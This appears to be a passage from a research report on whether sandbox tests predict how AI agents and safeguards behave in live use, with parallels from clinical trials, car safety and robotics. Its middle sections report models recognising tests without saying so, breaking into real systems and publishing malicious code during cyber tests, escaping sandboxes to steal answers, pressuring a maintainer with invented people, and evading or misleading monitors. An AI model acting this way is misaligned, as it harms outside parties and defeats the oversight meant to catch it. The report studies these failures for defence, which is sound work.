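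VibeLifeBench uses a fixed script, so testers can give every agent the same surprises and repeat them exactly. But only the information changes, such as flights, prices and messages, while the tools stay the same. An agent could learn to recheck its bookings and still have a guard that fails when a button's label changes from "Delete" to "Remove". TimeWarp and MCPEvol-Bench do change the pages or tools, but only in the ways their designers chose to simulate.

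## What happens when an agent misjudges whether it is in a test?

An agent can notice the differences between a test and live use, and may change its behaviour in response. If it suspects a test, it may be more careful than it would be with real customers, so its score will overstate how safely it behaves in live use. It may also mistake a live system for a test and do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

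### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for it when testing new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure how much awareness has grown.

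Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions, so counting only disclosures would wrongly suggest that awareness had fallen.

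Even a figure as high as 96% doesn't show whether suspicion changes behaviour. Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share a of its test runs and a share b of its live sessions. It causes harm at a rate hₛ when it suspects a test and hₙ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then:

live harm rate − test harm rate = (a − b) × (hₙ − hₛ)

AISI's 96% is an estimate only of how often the agent suspects a test during test runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent causes harm 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of live sessions, it would cause harm in about 1.2% of test runs and 4.6% of live sessions. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the two rates would be the same. If it were more suspicious in tests but suspicion made it more reckless, the test would overstate the harm in live use.

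To estimate how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that suspicion and measure the result. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. Test scores for such models are therefore too favourable. But changing a model's awareness is different from making the test more realistic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to live use.

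### Real systems mistaken for part of a test

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. All three companies used test environments from the same partner, Irregular. The environments should have had no internet access, but they were misconfigured and did. The developers had also switched off some safeguards that normally block hacking.

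Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but hadn't limited where it could search. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from runs that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is not a useful error rate, because in most of those runs the model probably never had a chance to mistake a live system for a test.

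OpenAI (2026) reports a similar case in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

| Model | What it reached | What it took this to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company that was taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it published malicious code | Part of a simulated internet |
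| An internal Anthropic research model (one run) | An unrelated company's systems | Targets for other contestants, in a replica of the internet |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | An outside organisation's computer | Part of the exercise |
| An OpenAI model | The website with the same name as its target | Part of the simulated environment |

The Opus 4.7 runs exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in one run the model also deleted a user's account. Fifteen real systems installed code that Mythos 5 published, and the model used a password-like credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) about the company's August 5 disclosure.

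AISI had a related incident in July, but it had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI could not be certain to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

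An agent's mistaken belief that it is in a test may not be the main cause of its attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its human targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

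Another July incident involved no such confusion. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Telling those models that Hugging Face was real would probably not have stopped them, because they were looking for a real copy of the answers.

### What happens when researchers change the cues

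In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic considered that explanation too strong, because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw a single tool response from the PyPI incident, they judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them as coming from real systems.

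Mythos 5's answers to later questions were also unreliable. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents after editing what the models saw, which comes closer to a test of how realism affects behaviour.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What it measured | Before | After |
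|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Replays with actions outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Replays in which the model used the company's systems | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | The same | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a stronger prohibition from the operator | The same | 69% | 0% |
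| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Replays in which the model backed off within 10 steps | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real | The same | 5.5% | 100% |

With the added signs, the share of replays in which Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and it stopped because it lacked permission.

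All these replays started partway through an attack, which may have made the models more likely to continue. In a related experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since then.

Anthropic tested newer models from the start of a task in a simulated exercise that they could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because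 of improved training or because they recognise the test.

In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. If those statements reflect what the model believed, hₙ is zero, and the harm in live use depends entirely on b, the share of live sessions that the model mistakes for tests. A simulation can't measure b because it contains no live sessions.

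### Why the cues are unreliable

Test and live systems usually differ in their names, dates, data and credentials, but any of these differences can be absent. The fictional companies in the security tests had the same names as real ones. Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged, and drew the same conclusion from genuine security certificates that it didn't recognise. When real security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters.

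Business software has the same problem. Developers often give a staging environment the same layout as production and fill it with similar data, so an agent may be unable to tell which one a command will affect. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had misjudged this.

Training may make agents too ready to assume that a system is fake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one when unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, so nobody lost money, but in live use the same reasoning would have led it to charge a real person. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts excused this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes.

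An agent doesn't need to be sure that a system is live before it takes care. Let p be the probability that the system is live, H the cost of the harm if it is, and C the cost of stopping to check. Checking is worthwhile whenever:

p × H > C

If checking whether a database is live costs $10 and deleting a live one would cost $100,000, an agent should check whenever the chance that the database is live is above 0.01%. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at one point in the PyPI incident, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and defended its next step.

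### Making tests more realistic

More realistic tests mainly help with the first problem, agents that behave well because they suspect a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic tool responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Anthropic suspects that its simulated people also give tests away, because their messages sound like a language model wrote them. Developers can remove some of these cues by building tests from production conversations.

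More realistic tests could make agents more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. If convincing systems often turn out to be simulated, an agent has less reason to believe that a convincing system is real. Mythos 5 dismissed the real internet as a very elaborate simulation. Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk, as happened when AISI connected its tests to the internet.

An easier improvement is for testers to state clearly which systems are in scope and give the agent a way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic gave the research model a quit command and told it there was no penalty for quitting, the model always gave up within four steps of losing its original target. Both measures still rely on the agent to respond sensibly, and Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder it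 had received only a few steps earlier.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the agent's belief

After its incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. It now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access and is adding finer controls on what the model can reach. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

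A business can keep production credentials out of staging. An agent without those credentials can't delete production data, even if it is wrong about which environment it is in. A service could also require every destructive command to name its intended environment, and refuse the command if the name doesn't match. An agent that mistook production for staging would then get an error instead of deleting live data.

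A safeguard that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake about whether it is in a test. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But reasoning can also help a monitor detect harm, since the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

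The guard in Claude Code doesn't see the agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's test, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the guard is instructed to allow. Information about the task can therefore mislead a guard even when it doesn't see the agent's reasoning.

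A capable agent may also evade a monitor that sees only its actions. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while such a monitor was running. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt in the sandboxes that took the most complex actions to escape, so stronger barriers also made the monitor more effective.

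## What have medicine, driving automation and robotics learned about results that do not carry over?

Researchers in medicine, road safety and robotics have been comparing test results with ordinary use for much longer than agent developers have. Each field found large gaps and developed a way to measure them. Whether agent developers can borrow those methods depends on what made them work.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

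A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so that a difference in results probably comes from the treatment. But Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, point out that randomisation doesn't ensure that a result applies to other patients, clinics or doctors.

In 1967, the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished between explanatory and pragmatic trials. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, researchers run an explanatory trial to understand whether two strictly defined treatments differ, and a pragmatic trial to decide which treatment to prefer. Explanatory trials estimate efficacy, while pragmatic trials estimate effectiveness.

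*Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* gives the example of a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make it work better. In an explanatory trial, the comparison group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy. In a pragmatic trial, that group starts radiotherapy immediately, as it would in ordinary care. The drug could do well in the first trial but badly in the second if the harm from the delay outweighs the drug's benefit.

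Approval prompts raise the same issue. A test that delays every refund equally, with or without a reviewer, measures only whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Comparing the reviewed agent with one that pays immediately would also measure how the delay affects customers whose refunds were correct.

A trial's choice of participants can also hide harm. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) that excluded people with recent cardiovascular problems and followed the rest for an average of eight months. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events, but the accepted explanation was that the comparison drug protected the heart. The risk became undeniable only after a later trial followed patients for longer and included some at higher risk. Narrow selection is common. In a survey of 749 people, only 4% of those with asthma would have qualified for the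 typical trial behind an international asthma guideline.

Treweek and Zwarenstein suggest starting with a small explanatory trial, run under ideal conditions, when researchers understand how a treatment should work. A treatment that fails there doesn't need a larger trial, but one that succeeds still needs a test in ordinary practice. Sandbox tests can screen safeguards in the same way, since a safeguard that misses obvious hazards in an easy sandbox is unlikely to do better with live services.

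Most trials fall somewhere between the two extremes. PRECIS-2, a tool for trial designers, scores a trial from 1 (ideal conditions) to 5 (usual care) in nine areas, which *Framing the conversation* lists. *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* explains that designers can plot the scores on a wheel and check whether the design suits the trial's purpose. For a guard on a shop's refund agent, the two ends of each scale might look like this:

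| PRECIS-2 domain | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Clear requests that testers selected | Every request that customers send |
| Recruitment | Paid testers | Customers who contact the shop anyway |
| Setting | A sandbox | The shop's live systems |
| Organisation | Extra engineers look after the guard | The shop's usual staff run it |
| Flexibility of delivery | One fixed configuration | Whatever settings each shop chooses |
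| Flexibility of adherence | Nobody can turn the guard off | Users can turn it off, as they normally could |
| Follow-up | Testers inspect every run | The shop relies on its ordinary records |
| Primary outcome | The guard flags the faulty call | Customers and the shop lose less money |
| Primary analysis | Leaves out sessions with the guard turned off | Counts every session |

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers would score low on recruitment and setting, but higher on outcome because it recorded whether people refused a dangerous command.

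### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so Google and Thai doctors tested an AI system that looks for the damage in photographs of the eye.

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) first tested a deep learning system on stored photographs from 7,517 patients in the national screening programme. The system detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, and had slightly more false alarms.

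The comparison left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images because the graders or the system considered them unreadable, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the system's performance. The expert panel also concentrated on images where the system and the graders disagreed, so it could miss errors that both had made. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimates to 86% for the system and 61% for the graders.

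In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied the system in use, observing and interviewing nurses at 11 Thai clinics during regular visits over eight months. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours.

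In response, the researchers changed the procedure to have eye specialists review unreadable images along with the patient's records, so that fewer patients had to travel unnecessarily (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system's accuracy held up well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics, where the system gave its results immediately. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. The 97% in the earlier study isn't directly comparable because it included milder cases. Since a specialist checked every image, the 2022 study doesn't show how safe the system would be on its own.

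So the test on stored photographs was a fairly good guide to how the system would judge readable images. It showed little about how often clinics would produce unreadable ones, or how a rejection would affect the patient. Developers of a guard could make the same mistake by leaving out of their tests the tool calls on which the guard timed out or lacked the information to decide. A live system has to either block or allow each of those calls.

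Monitoring can continue after release. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients Google's system had screened. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and graded the ones it missed as moderate, which would still lead to a referral.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

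The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

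Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those alerts were correct:

share of alerts that were correct = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined success. The researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore get credit for recognising sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but that the definition wasn't useful to hospitals.

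The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A test of a guard can leak the answer in the same way. If testers give the guard a complete transcript, an angry reply from the customer may reveal that the refund was wrong. In live use, the guard has to decide before the customer replies.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

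The alert thresholds didn't carry over between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. Even with local thresholds, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

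Agent developers can easily copy two of these practices. They can set a guard's threshold from their own traffic instead of accepting the vendor's default, and they can run a new guard silently beside the old one before relying on it. A silent run measures how often the guard flags hazards (d) but not how people respond (r), because nobody sees its warnings.

### A trial inside routine breast screening

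In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial there used AI to help decide how many radiologists should read each one. The trial was part of the national screening programme, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists.

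The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new procedure or the usual one. Its main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed it. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93 in groups of about 53,000. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no worse, and it did.

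Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual procedure. The medical reference service epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% for both, so AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Earlier results had shown 44% fewer readings for radiologists.

These results are much more useful to a health service than the AI's accuracy on stored images would be. The trial tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the AI, and followed the women to see who developed cancer. But it covered only one programme in one country, with experienced readers, and results can depend heavily on who uses a system. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but volunteers who consulted them did worse than people using a Google search,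 because of how the volunteers described their problems.

### Could developers run pragmatic trials of agent safeguards?

Randomised trials are easier to run on software than in medicine. A company can automatically assign each session at random to one of two safeguards, and its logs record most of what happens next. If leaving some users without protection would be too dangerous, the company can compare a new safeguard with the current one.

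Rare harm is a bigger obstacle. Suppose serious harm occurs in one session in 10,000 with the current guard (p₁ = 0.0001), and a new guard would halve that rate (p₂ = 0.00005). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 470,000 sessions

A large AI company could collect that many conversations quickly, but a shop whose agent handles 200 a day would need almost 13 years to fill both groups. Small developers would have to pool their data or measure something more common, such as refunds that staff later correct.

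Testers also have to find the harm. The Swedish trial could count cancers because women with symptoms see a doctor, who records the diagnosis. A customer who receives too large a refund may never mention it. If testers discover mistakes mainly through the safeguard itself, the agent will appear to make fewer mistakes when the safeguard misses more of them. They would need an independent check, such as a manual audit of the same random share of sessions in both groups.

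### Automatic braking on test tracks and roads

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, originally tested it by driving cars at 12 and 25 miles per hour towards a stationary target. The best systems avoided the target at both speeds.

IIHS measured the systems' effect on real roads by comparing police-reported crashes of the same car models with and without them. Jessica Cicchino's 2017 study for the institute found that collision warning combined with automatic braking reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle in front by about 50%. That is a large benefit, but well short of the best cars' perfect record on the track.

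Crash records for cars with pedestrian detection showed more clearly which conditions the track tests had left out. IIHS began rating these systems in 2019 with tests in daylight. In 2022, Cicchino reported that cars with pedestrian detection had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no reduction on dark roads without street lights, where the systems' sensors get the least information. More daylight tests could not have revealed this gap. IIHS then added tests at night.

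Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. In 2024, IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic braking already prevented. IIHS also rated 14 systems on how well they kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse, and gave 11 of them the lowest grade.

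These findings matter for confirmation prompts because a supervising driver and a user who approves an agent's actions have similar jobs. Both watch a system that is usually right and must notice the rare occasion when it isn't. Testing the automation alone gives little evidence of how well people will do this.

Field crash data could show whether a car feature reduced crashes because thousands of nearly identical vehicles were on the road with and without it, and because police and insurers recorded crashes independently of the manufacturer. Registrations and insurance records also provided the number of vehicles at risk, which is the denominator for a crash rate. Agent developers have logs that could supply a denominator, but usually no outside body records wrong refunds or deleted files in a standard form. Public incident reports, such as those about PocketOS and Yue's inbox, show that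 a failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Waymo's good average and its construction-zone failures

Waymo runs cars without a human driver, so its safety record doesn't depend on a passenger's attention. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

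On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Both facts can be true because an average gives rare situations very little weight. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual closure, and that Waymo's cars have ten times the human crash rate there and 18% of the human rate everywhere else:

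crash rate compared with human drivers = 0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.181

The overall reduction would still round to 82%. These closure figures are illustrative, and the real incidents injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them. A safeguard's average can hide a similar gap, since a guard that blocks 99% of harmful actions overall might block none that involve a tool added last week.

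After the failures, regulators and Waymo withdrew the cars from freeways, but service on city streets continued. An agent's developer could likewise suspend its ability to issue refunds after a failure and still let it look up orders, provided the payment software can enforce that limit.

### Measuring whether a simulator predicts a robot's performance

Robotics researchers have tackled the problem most directly, by running the same tests in simulation and on real robots. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that a simulator doesn't need to look real, as long as a method that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot.

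They tested this with a small wheeled robot that had to reach a given point without getting stuck on obstacles:

1. They set up a room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and made a 3D scan of each.
2. They loaded the scans into Habitat, a widely used simulator.
3. They ran nine navigation programs on the same five routes in each arrangement, three times in the room and three times in the simulator, for a total of 810 runs.
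4. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores were related.

For that last step, they used the ordinary Pearson correlation. If program i has a success rate of xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in the room, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

correlation = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means that the simulated scores do not help predict the real ones. With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

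One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as a character in a video game does, while the real robot stopped when it touched something. Programs trained in Habitat had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts through places where a real robot could not go.

Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and varied the amount of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked five of 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order, down from nine.

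Adding movement error to make the simulator more realistic didn't help. The best setting had none, perhaps because the error model didn't match the real robot. But Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine programs and room, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new programs elsewhere.

Some agent sandboxes have an equivalent of wall-sliding, such as mocked payment tools that make every retry after a timeout harmless. Near-perfect scores are another warning sign, because if every guard passes nearly every sandbox test, the scores can't show which will do best in live use.

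A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated numbers are right. If three guards miss 1%, 2% and 3% of hazards in a sandbox and 10%, 20% and 30% in live use, the correlation is 1. Sandbox results would correctly show which guard is best but understate every miss rate by a factor of ten.

### SIMPLER and its successors

Later work has moved from wheeled robots to robot arms. Researchers use SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real laboratory setups, to test policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the copies match the camera views, appearance and controls of the real setups.

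SIMPLER adds a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), because some ranking errors matter more than others. For each policy, testers take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these differences. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time. If the simulator swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or 3.3 percentage points. If it reverses the whole order, the MMRV is 23.3 points.

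The simulator SIMPLER ranked robot policies much as real tests did in its original evaluation, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). The rankings matched less well when other researchers tried different tasks and newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five policies, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

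REALM was also the only simulator in which the policies had the same weaknesses as on the real robot. Unfamiliar objects hurt real performance most, and SIMPLER's tests didn't include them. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or image quality. These figures are rough, with only five policies and five real runs per condition, but they suggest that a simulator can predict one kind of failure well and be useless for another.

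Other recent simulators report higher correlations, though mostly for simple tasks:

| Simulator | Correlation with real success | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | 0.83 | Its developers' own comparison, as cited in *Tacinf* |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 0.96 | Picking up objects, with 752 real tasks |
| *X2Real* | 0.96 | General handling of objects |
| *X2Real* | 0.74 | All its tasks, including precise ones |

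*MolmoSpaces* (2026) ran fewer real trials of opening and closing tasks, so its results for those are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) tested one policy on several tasks, which shows whether the simulator can separate easy tasks from hard ones but not whether it can rank policies. In one task, the policy put a spoon in a bowl 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but it did so differently in each. *Tacinf* (2026), which concerns robots with a sense of touch, therefore compares grip force as well as success.

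Simulators can also miss a physical detail that determines the outcome. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that opens a drawer easily in simulation but not in reality, because the real drawer has a catch and a soft-close mechanism. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can prevent gains in simulation from carrying over to a real robot. If developers keep adjusting a policy to raise its simulated score, the policy may exploit those differences, as the wall-sliding programs did.

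### Using a few real runs to correct many simulated ones

Paired runs can do more than grade a simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses a small number of them to correct a large number of simulated runs. In simplified form:

corrected rate = rate in all simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Suppose a guard lets harm through in 2% of 10,000 sandbox runs. Testers repeat 200 of the tasks with live services and find harm in 7% of them, compared with 3% for the same 200 in the sandbox. Adding that difference of 4 percentage points to the original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 6%. The 200 tasks must be a random sample of the full set, or the correction may not apply to the rest. *Physical AI* reports that this method needs 20–25% fewer real trials than using real trials alone for a similarly precise estimate,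 so most of the real trials are still necessary.

Robotics researchers can pair simulated and real runs because they control the conditions of both. They can put the same cup in the same place, repeat a failed grasp, and accept some breakage. Agent testers can come close by using their own mailboxes, spare accounts and small payments to themselves, and some have begun to pair sandbox and live results. But they can't repeat an email to a real customer under identical conditions, because the customer remembers the first one. They also can't let an agent delete a stranger's data to see whether the stranger can recover it.

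### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Medical and robotic tests usually concern something that stays the same long enough to study. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. A guard tested for that long would be obsolete by the end, and so would the agent it protected. A robot's room keeps the same layout, but the tools and websites an agent uses can change within weeks. Agent developers therefore need short, repeatable trials and can't rely on a single large one for years.

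A more serious difference is that agents face attackers, who look for the situations that a safeguard handles badly and then repeat them. The averages in medicine and driving describe situations that arise more or less by chance, since tumours don't change shape to evade the AI that reads mammograms and few pedestrians look for lighting in which a car can't detect them.

Pragmatic trials and field data can still measure ordinary mistakes, such as refunds to the wrong customer. For attacks, they measure only how well a safeguard worked against the attackers active at the time, so developers also need testers who adapt their attacks to the safeguard.

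## Have staged tests ever predicted live results?

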